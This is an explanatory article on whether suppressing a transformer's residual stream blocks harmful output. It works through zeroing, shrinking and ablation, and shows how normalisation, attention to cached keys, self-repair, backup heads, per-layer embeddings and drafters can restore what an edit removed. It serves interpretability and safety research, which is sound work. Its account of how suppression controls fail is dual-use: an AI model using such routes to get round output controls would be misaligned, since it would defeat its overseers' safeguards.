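# Does suppressing a transformer's residual stream prevent harmful output?

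## How does text come out of the residual stream?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI chat assistants run on such models. The model keeps a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, for each piece of text. Every layer of the network reads from that vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Course notes from Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, trace the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

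Everything the model writes comes out of the residual stream, so the stream is a natural place to try to block harmful output. Suppression means any intervention that removes, shrinks, limits or overwrites part or all of the stream. Whether it prevents harmful text depends on the steps that turn the stream into text.

### From prompt to scores

A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position.

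The layers come next. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, analysed have the pre-normalisation design, in which each layer makes two additions to the stream h:

h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) rescales the copy of the vector that goes into the sublayer and leaves the stream itself unscaled. This matters when someone shrinks the stream.

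Attn stands for attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. It then multiplies that average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with the three-token prompt "refund order please", where the last position puts 30.9 per cent of its weight on "refund", 44.0 per cent on "order" and 25.1 per cent on itself. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

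Since both steps are additions, the stream after any layer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP sublayer so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A layer can cancel something in the stream only by adding its opposite, and some layers do seem to do this. Csordás, Manning and Potts found that in Llama 3.1 70B, most layers in the first half add vectors pointing partly against the existing stream, while layers from about the middle onwards mostly reinforce it. They measured this on only ten school-level maths problems.

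After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one learned vector per vocabulary token:

logits = Norm(h_last) · W_U

A token's logit is a score that is high when the token's learned vector lines up well with the final state of the stream. The model can compute these scores at every position in the prompt, but only those at the last position affect the next token. Hydari and Iqbal's toy model leaves out the final normalisation and adds a small constant to one score. Its vocabulary has four tokens, and the stream at the last position is (1.0, 0.5). The scores are 2.5 for *lookup_order*, 1.35 for *escalate_case*, 1.0 for *ask_clarify* and −1.0 for *deny_request*.

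### From scores to a token

Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. At T = 1, the toy scores become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering T to 0.5 raises *lookup_order* to 0.869 and lowers *deny_request* to about 0.001. At T = 2, *lookup_order* is 0.453 and *deny_request* is 0.079. Raising T from 0.5 to 2 therefore makes the least likely token roughly a hundred times more probable without changing the residual stream.

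The decoder is the part of the software that picks the token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token. A sampling decoder draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at T = 1 it would pick *deny_request* about once in fifty draws. Many decoders first trim the list of possible tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Everything before the draw is ordinary arithmetic and, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, gives the same probabilities each time under controlled conditions. The explicit randomness is in the decoder, outside the residual stream.

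Softmax turns any finite set of scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the decoder always has a token to pick.

### The generation loop

Each run of the model yields one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each token becomes part of the input to every later step, so sampling one different token can change the rest of the answer. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens.

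To avoid recomputing the whole text at every step, current systems store the attention keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache. At each new step, the model computes a residual stream only for the newest token, starting from that token's embedding, and attention at each layer reads the earlier positions' keys and values from the cache. Only the chosen token and the cache carry over to the next step, not the final vector.

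If an operator starts suppressing the residual stream halfway through an answer, the cache still holds keys and values computed before suppression began. Later tokens still attend to them unless someone clears or recomputes the cache.

The effect of an edit also depends on its layer. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, only at positions up to a chosen point, and measured the change at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had hardly any effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. But these late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the token the model was currently predicting. This suggests that a late-layer edit confined to the prompt might have little effect on the answer. The experiment used math problems, though, and the layers may contribute differently to a harmful answer.

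The loop ends when the answer reaches a length limit, when someone cancels the request, or when the decoder picks the end token, a special vocabulary entry that the serving software treats as a signal to stop. An operator can also cause any of these deliberately.

### Kinds of suppression

Let *a* be the activation being edited, which may be the whole residual stream at one position or the output of one component that writes to the stream. Let *v* be a direction, a vector of length one that researchers have linked to a property such as refusal. The main interventions replace *a* as follows.

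| Intervention | New value of *a* | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | Delete the activation |
| Shrinking | s·a, with s between 0 and 1 | Keep the direction, reduce the size |
| Averaging | μ | Put in the mean over a reference set of prompts |
| Overwriting | a(x′) | Put in the value from another prompt x′ |
| Projecting out | a − (a·v)v | Remove the component along v |
| Clamping | a + (c − a·v)v | Hold the component along v at a fixed value c |
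| Capping | a − max(0, a·v − τ)v | Trim the component along v only where it exceeds the ceiling τ |
| Steering | a + αv | Push the activation along v by a chosen amount α |

Ablation usually means replacing an activation with zero, an average or an unrelated value. Clamping at c = 0 is the same as projecting out. A sparse autoencoder is a trained network that splits an activation into many separate features. When the target is one of these features, its value replaces a·v and its output vector replaces v. Steering redirects the stream without necessarily removing anything from it.

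In the toy model, projecting out the first coordinate of the vector (1.0, 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5), and the four scores become 0.5, 0.35, 0.5 and 0. The probability of *lookup_order* drops from 0.637 to 0.288, as intended, but the probability of *deny_request* rises from 0.019 to 0.175. Removing something from the stream moves probability to other tokens, so anyone making such an edit has to check which tokens became more likely.

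Zero is not a neutral value inside a trained network, so zeroing is less clean than it looks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zeroing usually puts the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training. A layer whose average output is far from zero may be supplying a constant that later layers depend on, and zeroing removes that constant along with everything else.

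Averaging avoids much of this, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that a mean removes only the information that varies across the reference prompts and preserves whatever they share. If every reference prompt asks for something dangerous, the average still contains the information that the request is dangerous. Overwriting with activations from a random prompt has the same limitation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests another variant, which substitutes a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's predictions.

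An intervention can also apply at one layer or all of them, at the last token or every token, and at the first generation step or throughout the answer, so "we suppressed the stream" can describe many different experiments. Usually, the edit sets the activation at the chosen spot and the rest of the computation runs normally, so later layers work from the edited vector and add their results to it.

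Lincroft and colleagues changed a model's answer by overwriting part of its residual stream. The model normally completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". They ran it on a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, copied the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower", and pasted it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The model then answered "Paris". Replacing one vector was enough in this prompt, which was built so that a single fact decides the answer.

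### Reading the stream partway through

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, lets researchers look at the stream before the last layer. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer ℓ:

lens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) · W_U

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. It lists the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, applied the lens to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, using 330 English idioms with the last word missing. Almost every layer typically moved the reading a little closer to the right word. In Llama 3.1 70B, the lens's top five tokens start to match the model's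 final top five around the middle of the network.

The lens can mislead. In two older models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that its top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Their tuned lens learns a small correction for each layer so that the reading matches the final output more closely. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a change at one layer affects the top of the network on average. Researchers compute this average once, from web text (*MicroLens*, 2026). Barez and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens's readings are most informative between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

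The logit lens and the tuned lens show what can be decoded from the stream, which may differ from what later layers use. In the Eiffel example, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for the "Tower" vector, but pasting that vector in produced "Paris". Even if the lens shows no harmful token in a suppressed stream, the stream may still hold the information in a form that the lens does not detect.

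### Three claims about a suppressed model

The claim that an activation is suppressed is about numbers inside a run of the model, and anyone with access to the internals can check it by measuring the vector after the edit. It applies only to the layers, positions and steps that were edited, and does not establish what the rest of the network does next.

The claim that a behaviour is suppressed is about text, over many prompts and, where the decoder samples, over repeated draws from each. The common measure is the harmful-answer rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge finds that the model gave the harmful content. Changing an activation as intended does not show that the behaviour is suppressed. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers may not be able to control a behaviour reliably even when they have causally validated its mechanism, and that an intervention that works on one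 model may fail on another. Harmful text can also be absent without an edit, since a model that refuses a request has suppressed nothing in its stream.

Generation stops when the software running the decoding loop meets one of its stopping conditions, such as a length limit. Setting every activation to zero doesn't by itself stop generation, because the model still produces token probabilities and the loop keeps appending tokens. An answer that stops at its length limit may also have included the harmful part several hundred tokens earlier.

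## What does a model write if its whole residual stream is silenced?

In the most extreme form of suppression, an operator sets the residual stream to zero at one layer, for every token position and at every generation step, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The layer equations determine what happens next, so the results for zeroing are derivations rather than experimental findings, and they hold for any model that fits the stated assumptions.

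### Zeroing a model without biases

A bias is a learned constant that part of a network adds to its result whatever the input is. Suppose a model has no biases and normalises with RMSNorm, which divides a vector x by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here γ is a learned list of multipliers, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If x is zero, the result is zero.

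Attention then multiplies its weight matrices by a zero vector, so the queries, keys and values are all zero. Every query-key score is 0, so softmax weights all positions equally, and the average of the zero values is zero. In the MLP, the first matrix outputs zero, common nonlinear functions such as GELU map zero to zero, and the second matrix outputs zero again. Both sublayers therefore add zero to the stream, which stays zero through every later layer. After the last layer, every token gets a logit of 0.

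With V tokens in the vocabulary, softmax gives each token a probability of 1/V. Changing the temperature T makes no difference, since a logit of 0 divided by T is still 0. A sampling decoder draws tokens uniformly at random. In greedy decoding, all tokens tie, and if the software always breaks ties the same way, it picks the same token at every step.

The layers before the edit still process the prompt, but in the standard design their results reach later layers only through the stream, so zeroing it erases them. Positional information doesn't get through either. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. As *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes for the older model GPT-J, these encodings act inside attention and never enter the stream. Rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero.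 Some other models add a position vector to each token embedding at the start, so the operator has to zero the stream after that addition, or the position vectors will remain.

A zeroed model without biases gives a rare word fragment the same probability as "the", so its output would be a jumble of fragments, punctuation and bytes. Models running normally, by contrast, lean towards common words when they are uncertain. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the more spread out the predictions of the small open model Pythia 410M were, the closer they tended to be to the token frequencies in its training text.

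### Zeroing a model with biases

GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias β. Their MLPs have biases as well:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

When the residual stream x is zero, LayerNorm outputs its bias, β. The sublayers take β as input and add further constants, so the stream becomes nonzero again immediately after the edit.

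The values that fill the residual stream don't depend on the prompt. Every position starts from zero and receives the same constants, so the attention values are identical at every position. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so neither the number of positions nor the attention weights change the result. The same is true at each later layer. The final stream is therefore one fixed vector, and the model gives the same probabilities for every prompt and at every step.

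Those probabilities need not be equal. Depending on the learned constants, the model might put most of the probability on a single token. Greedy decoding picks the same token at every step. If that is the end token, the answer is empty. Otherwise, the token repeats until the length limit. Sampling draws each token independently from the same distribution, so the text could have plausible word frequencies but no grammar, except by luck.

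Both derivations require zeroing the residual stream at every position and at every generation step. If only the newest token's position is zeroed, the model can still use earlier tokens through attention. If the zeroing stops after a few tokens, the next tokens can draw on the prompt again, at least through the layers below the edit.

### What random tokens can contain

If a model has no biases and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, zeroing its residual stream makes every token equally likely. The chance that the first twenty tokens form one particular passage is then (1/128,256)^20, or about 1 in 10^102. Even if a trillion passages were equally harmful, the chance of getting one of them would be about 1 in 10^90. Zeroing therefore rules out weapon instructions for all practical purposes.

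Uniform random output can still contain offensive words. In 4,096 draws, a given token has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing. If the vocabulary contained a hundred offensive words as single tokens, at least one would appear in about 96 per cent of answers of that length. A filter that searches for banned words would flag such an answer, even though a judge looking for usable instructions would pass it.

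The same figure applies to the end token:

1 − (1 − 1/128,256)^4,096 ≈ 0.031

About 97 per cent of answers would run to a limit of 4,096 tokens. Without a limit, the end token would appear after 128,256 tokens on average. A larger vocabulary makes a natural ending rarer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries for its family of open models, which lowers the chance of ending before the limit to about 1.6 per cent with one end token. A zeroed model cannot raise the end token's score once its answer is complete, as a model running normally can.

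If the model has biases, the end token has a fixed probability q at each step, so a sampled answer averages 1/q tokens, which could be two or two million. Silencing the stream therefore removes the answer's content, while its length depends on chance or on the software.

### Shrinking the stream

Multiplying the stream by a small number looks like a milder form of zeroing, but normalisation largely undoes it. Suppose the operator multiplies the final stream, just before the last normalisation, by a factor s. If the mean square of the stream is 1 before the edit, the normalised vector keeps its direction and shrinks to this fraction of its former size:

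s / √(s² + ε)

The fraction is close to 1 as long as s² is much larger than ε, because the stream and the number dividing it shrink together. The edit starts to have a noticeable effect only when s² gets near ε. The results below assume an ε of 0.00001.

| Final stream multiplied by | Size left after normalisation | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 1.05 |
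| 0.001 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 | 3% | 32 |
| 0 | 0% | uniform draws |

The last column follows from the softmax formula. Without biases, scaling the normalised vector to 30 per cent of its size also scales the logits to 30 per cent, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 3.3.

Scaling down the final residual stream by 99.9 per cent multiplies every token's score by the same positive number, so the ranking of the tokens does not change. A greedy decoder therefore picks the same token at every step, and a model that would have written a harmful answer still writes it word for word. Rounding errors could in principle change the order of two nearly tied tokens.

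Sampling is more sensitive. Suppose one token scores 20 points above the other 128,255, which are tied. At temperature 1, its probability is 99.97 per cent. At temperature 3.3, it falls to about 0.3 per cent because the other tokens' small probabilities add up. But if the decoder first keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, it rises to about 90 per cent. The same shrunken stream can therefore produce mostly noise or a mostly intact answer, depending on a decoder setting.

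Noise also tends to compound as a model writes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) had the base version of Llama 3.1 70B continue web text at several temperatures. At a high temperature, the model's next-token probabilities became more spread out as the text went on, and at low temperatures they became more concentrated. If shrinking the final stream acts like raising the temperature, sampled answers should become less coherent as they get longer. This is an inference, because the experiment changed the temperature and not the stream.

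Real streams are often larger than those in the table, so scaling them down has less effect after normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium reached a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other positions. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so the mean square at ordinary positions is probably over 100. At a mean square of 100 and the same ε, multiplying the stream by 0.001 would leave the normalised vector at 95 per cent of its size, and multiplying it by 0.0001 would leave it at 30 per cent.

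If the LayerNorm has a bias, rescaling is not exactly equivalent to changing the temperature. The bias is added after the rescaling, so it stays the same size while everything else shrinks. As s falls, the logits move towards the scores that the bias alone would give, and the ranking of tokens can change.

Shrinking the stream at a middle layer has little effect on the size of the next sublayer's output. The sublayer normalises its input, so it receives nearly the same vector as before. It then adds its output to the shrunken stream. Suppose that output is usually a tenth as long as the stream. Multiplying the stream by 0.01 makes the output about ten times as long as what is left of the stream. The sum therefore consists mostly of the sublayer's output, which the sublayer still computed from the stream's earlier contents.

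The layers above then receive an unusual mixture, so greedy decoding may pick other tokens, though we can't work out from the arithmetic alone what text the model would write. The balance between the stream and each layer's addition would shift most in the later layers of a model like Llama 3.1 70B, where Csordás and colleagues found that the stream's norm has grown large and most layers add little relative to it.

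### Evidence from entropy neurons

Some models seem to adjust their confidence by rescaling the final residual stream. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a small set of neurons (entries in an MLP's intermediate vector) in GPT-2 models that change the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out those probabilities are. They proposed that these entropy neurons work through the final LayerNorm.

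Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction error over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the calculation while holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a substantial one for six entropy neurons, and for some of those six only a small fraction of the effect remained. So the entropy neurons affect the output mostly by changing the number that LayerNorm divides by.

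In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 token scores, but about a dozen of the 768 independent directions have almost no effect on any score. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, which form the matrix's effective null space. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer without directly favouring any token. Normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks the part that does affect the scores.

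If an entropy neuron adds a null-space vector at right angles to the rest of the stream and about 3.2 times as long, the useful part comes out of RMSNorm at 30 per cent of its former size. This is the same reduction as in the 0.001 row of the table. The neuron gets this effect through normalisation, which an operator who shrinks the whole stream has to overcome.

If the temperature argument is right, such a change should alter the model's confidence but not its choice of token. Stolfo and colleagues saw roughly this in LLaMA2 7B, where fixing certain last-layer neurons at their averages changed the entropy but rarely the most probable token. They also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, which the model can predict with high confidence. When they kept a single entropy neuron from rising above its earlier average during the repeat, the entropy fell by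 up to 70 per cent.

Later work on Gemma 2 2B, a newer model that uses RMSNorm, supports the mechanism. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that lie largely in the null space, and ablated them one at a time. Ablating some of them shifted the entropy much more than ablating random features did, and the shift shrank when they froze the RMSNorm divisor. Other null-space features had a negligible effect, so entropy control may be only one use of this part of the stream.

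Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing the LayerNorm divisors with fixed numbers, one at a time, and fine-tuning the models to adapt. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons no longer had any effect on prediction error. The model also became more confident, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Because nothing in such a model compensates for shrinking, multiplying the final stream by 0.01 would act like a temperature of 100, ignoring biases, compared with only 1.05 for the model in the table.

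AI assistants are base models that have been trained further after learning to predict text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their further-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, so the mechanism probably survives in assistants. All this evidence comes from open models much smaller than today's leading systems. It also concerns changes the network itself can make. None of these experiments shrank a whole stream to block a harmful answer.

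### Routes around the stream

The derivations for zeroing assume that the prompt reaches later layers only through the stream, which isn't true of some current models. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, use per-layer embeddings. According to Google's documentation, these give each layer its own small embedding for every token, so a layer above the edit can look up which token it is processing even if the stream no longer carries that information. Google DeepMind counts 2.34 billion parameters in E2B's per-layer embedding tables, out of about 5 billion in the whole model.

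Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, give equations for a simplified version, which they use in a Gemma-based model that produces vectors for search instead of text. At each layer, with learned matrices p, g and u, the model computes:

P = RMSNorm(p · T)

G = GELU(g · H′)

U = RMSNorm(u · (G ⊙ P))

H = H′ + U

T is the token's original embedding and H′ is the stream after the layer's usual computation. G is a gate that controls how much of the token information P gets through. If H′ is exactly zero and the gate has no bias, then G and U are both zero and no token information gets through. If the gate has a bias, G is not zero, and each position receives information about its own token again. Attention in later layers can then use information from the prompt.

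Shrinking the stream still lets token information in, even without a bias. If the operator reduces H′ to a hundredth of its size, the entries of G become very small but not zero. Unless the product is so small that ε dominates the denominator, the second RMSNorm scales it back up to nearly full size. The layer then adds this vector of token information to a stream at a hundredth of its size. This applies to Gemma 4's text-writing models only if they use the same kind of gate, with their lookup tables supplying P.

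E2B and E4B also share stored keys and values between layers, at ratios of 20/35 and 18/42, which presumably means that 20 of E2B's 35 layers reuse keys and values from other layers. If the edit comes after the layer that computed them, they still carry information from the prompt. A zero query matches every key equally, so attention would add a plain average of the unsuppressed values to the empty stream. That average would lose much of the word order but would still differ between prompts.

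Both routes lead back into the residual stream, so an operator can block them by zeroing the stream at every step, after the last addition and before the unembedding. Without biases, every token then gets the same logit, whatever the earlier layers did.

Gemma 4 also comes with a drafter, a small network that speeds up writing by proposing several tokens ahead. It has its own embedder and reads the main model's last-layer activations and stored keys and values. If the operator zeroes only the main model's final stream, the drafter may still propose coherent text from the stored keys and values. In the standard scheme, the main model checks every proposal, and the software accepts a token with a probability equal to the main model's probability divided by the drafter's, capped at 1. If the drafter gives a token 90 per cent and the zeroed main model gives it 1 in 262,000, the software would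 accept it about four times in a million. Software that skipped this check would print the drafter's text.

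## Can later layers rebuild what was suppressed?

Zeroing the whole residual stream at every position leaves later layers with no information from the prompt. In practice, researchers usually edit much less, such as one position, one layer or one component. The rest of the network then runs as usual and can restore part of what the edit removed.

There are three ways later layers can rebuild what was suppressed. Attention can reread earlier positions that still hold the information. Other components can change their output after the edit and make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Or other layers may already have been doing the same work, so losing one makes little difference. Each needs a different remedy. For example, editing every position stops attention from rereading the prompt but has no effect on a second component that does the same job as the suppressed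 one.

### Zeroing only the newest position

An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Suppose an operator zeroes the stream only at the newest position, n, in a model without biases. As in the fully zeroed model, each head's query at that position is then zero and gives all n positions a weight of 1/n. The value at position n is zero as well, but the key-value cache still holds the values of the earlier positions. Each head therefore returns their plain average:

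output = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_(n−1)) / n

In the toy prompt "refund order please", attention from the last position normally favours "order". Zeroing that position's residual stream makes its query zero, so "refund" and "order" each get a third of the weight, and the head returns a third of the sum of their values. The layer adds this to the empty stream, which now contains information about the prompt again. In the next layer the query is no longer zero, so attention can again favour some positions over others.

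*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) ablates heads by setting their attention weights equal, so that the weights no longer depend on the content of the text, though the values still do. In a long prompt, averaging blurs the values together and usually produces a much shorter vector than a single value, but normalisation scales it back up before the next sublayer.

In a model with biases, every token has the same nonzero query after zeroing. This query can match some keys better than others, so attention is selective from the first layer after the edit.

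The upper layers do lose the newest token, since only the zeroed vector carried it to them. If the operator zeroes the newest position at every step, starting with the last token of the prompt, the upper layers receive none of the answer's tokens. They can still use the rest of the prompt and the number of tokens that follow it, but the next-token probabilities don't depend on which words the model has already written. The output would probably contain words related to the prompt in no sensible order. If the operator zeroes the newest position at only one step, later steps can use an almost complete cache.

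### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output from a different prompt, then measured how this changed the amount each later layer added to the score of the model's top answer.

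When attention layer 18 was ablated in one example, attention layer 20 added much more to the answer's score than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. For ablations at middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

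If a layer had added 2 points to a token's score, removing that layer would lower the score by about 0.6 points after later layers repaired part of the loss. The token's odds would fall by about 45 per cent, compared with 86 per cent without the repair. On average, the repair was incomplete for every layer past the thirteenth, so ablating those layers still had some effect.

Self-repair occurs in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This rules out dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected, as the general cause.

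In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data and replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head had a direct effect of 0.5 points and replacing its output lowered the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model had repaired 0.3.

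Many heads in the later layers showed partial repair, and the same was true in other model families. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, from hardly any to enough to raise the score above its level before the ablation.

Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except that normalisation, the change in the token's score is:

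Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S and S′ are the numbers that the normalisation divides by before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. An important head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and makes S′ smaller than S. Suppose the token's score was 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

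Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent and treat the result as a rough indication. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, the normalisation divisor shrank in 91 per cent of cases when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, and in all cases when they replaced it with zeros. Zeroing a head that had been helping could even raise the correct token's score. This is another reason not to treat zeroing a component as the strongest form of suppression.

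Another part of the repair comes from neurons that counteract what a head has added. If a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most active one made up for at least 10 per cent of a head's effect in over 40 per cent of the cases studied.

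The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, though. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten most active in repair on at most 16 per cent of the tokens where repair was strongest. Switching off a short, fixed list of neurons would therefore probably not prevent self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that later components do not switch to a special mode when something breaks. Instead, a component r responds to the signal from the ablated part along a straight line:

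E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, γ_r is a fixed gain, and own_r is the part of the response that doesn't depend on the signal. Ablation corresponds to one value of λ. In four models, 68 of 81 downstream directions followed this linear relationship on a task about judging facts. If this holds more widely, an operator could measure the gain with small edits and predict how much later layers will offset a larger one. So far, the evidence comes from one kind of task.

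### Backup heads

Some components contribute little until others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) studied these components in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found three heads that copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads.

Ablating the three main heads reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29 points, while the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the main heads again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The lead fell by another 0.57 points.

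Tests on an intact model can provably fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. An operator who suppresses the heads that such tests link to a harmful answer could therefore miss the backups.

Conditional co-ablation measures the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. For the best method that used only the intact model, the figure was 67 per cent.

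The backups' growth in importance was specific to removing the three main heads. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups. Normalisation did not explain most of the growth, because the backups kept about 80 per cent of it with the divisors held fixed.

An incompleteness score measures how much of this behaviour a proposed list of heads captures. Removing the three main heads lowers the right name's lead both in the full model and in a reduced model where only the listed heads are active. The score is the difference between these two drops, so zero means that the reduced model responds to the removal as the full one does.

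| Heads in the reduced model | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit, tested without the backups | 0.47 |
| Full circuit from earlier work | 0.30 |
| Primary circuit plus eight heads from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| Primary circuit plus eight heads from a simpler ranking | 0.18 |
| Primary circuit plus eight random heads | 0.50 |

The simpler ranking is based only on which heads matter after the main ones are removed. It has the lowest score, but ablating its heads along with the main ones disturbed unrelated text more than three times as much as ablating the heads selected with conditional co-ablation. A low score therefore doesn't show that a list contains the right heads, and even the best list here leaves part of the response unexplained.

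Evidence from other settings is weaker. In GPT-2 Small, the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads selected by the ranking always worked better than adding random ones.

### Redundancy between layers

A model can also keep its prediction because other layers were already supporting it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the edited models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. Removing middle layers did the least damage. Deleting the first layer ruined the model's predictions, spreading probability over a very wide range of tokens.

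Lad and colleagues suspect that adding each layer's output to the residual stream creates many short paths through the network. These paths would jointly determine the predicted next token, so losing one would rarely change it.

A model can even make the same prediction after almost all of its components at that position are zeroed. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model without biases that was the size of GPT-2 Small and had about 46,000 MLP neurons and attention channels. He kept the eight that contributed most to a prediction, zeroed all the others at that position, and ran the model again. It still chose the same token. Keeping eight random components instead failed to preserve the token in all 115 predictions tested. In twelve models trained by other people, with up to 7 billion parameters, the number of components needed ranged from two to sixteen.

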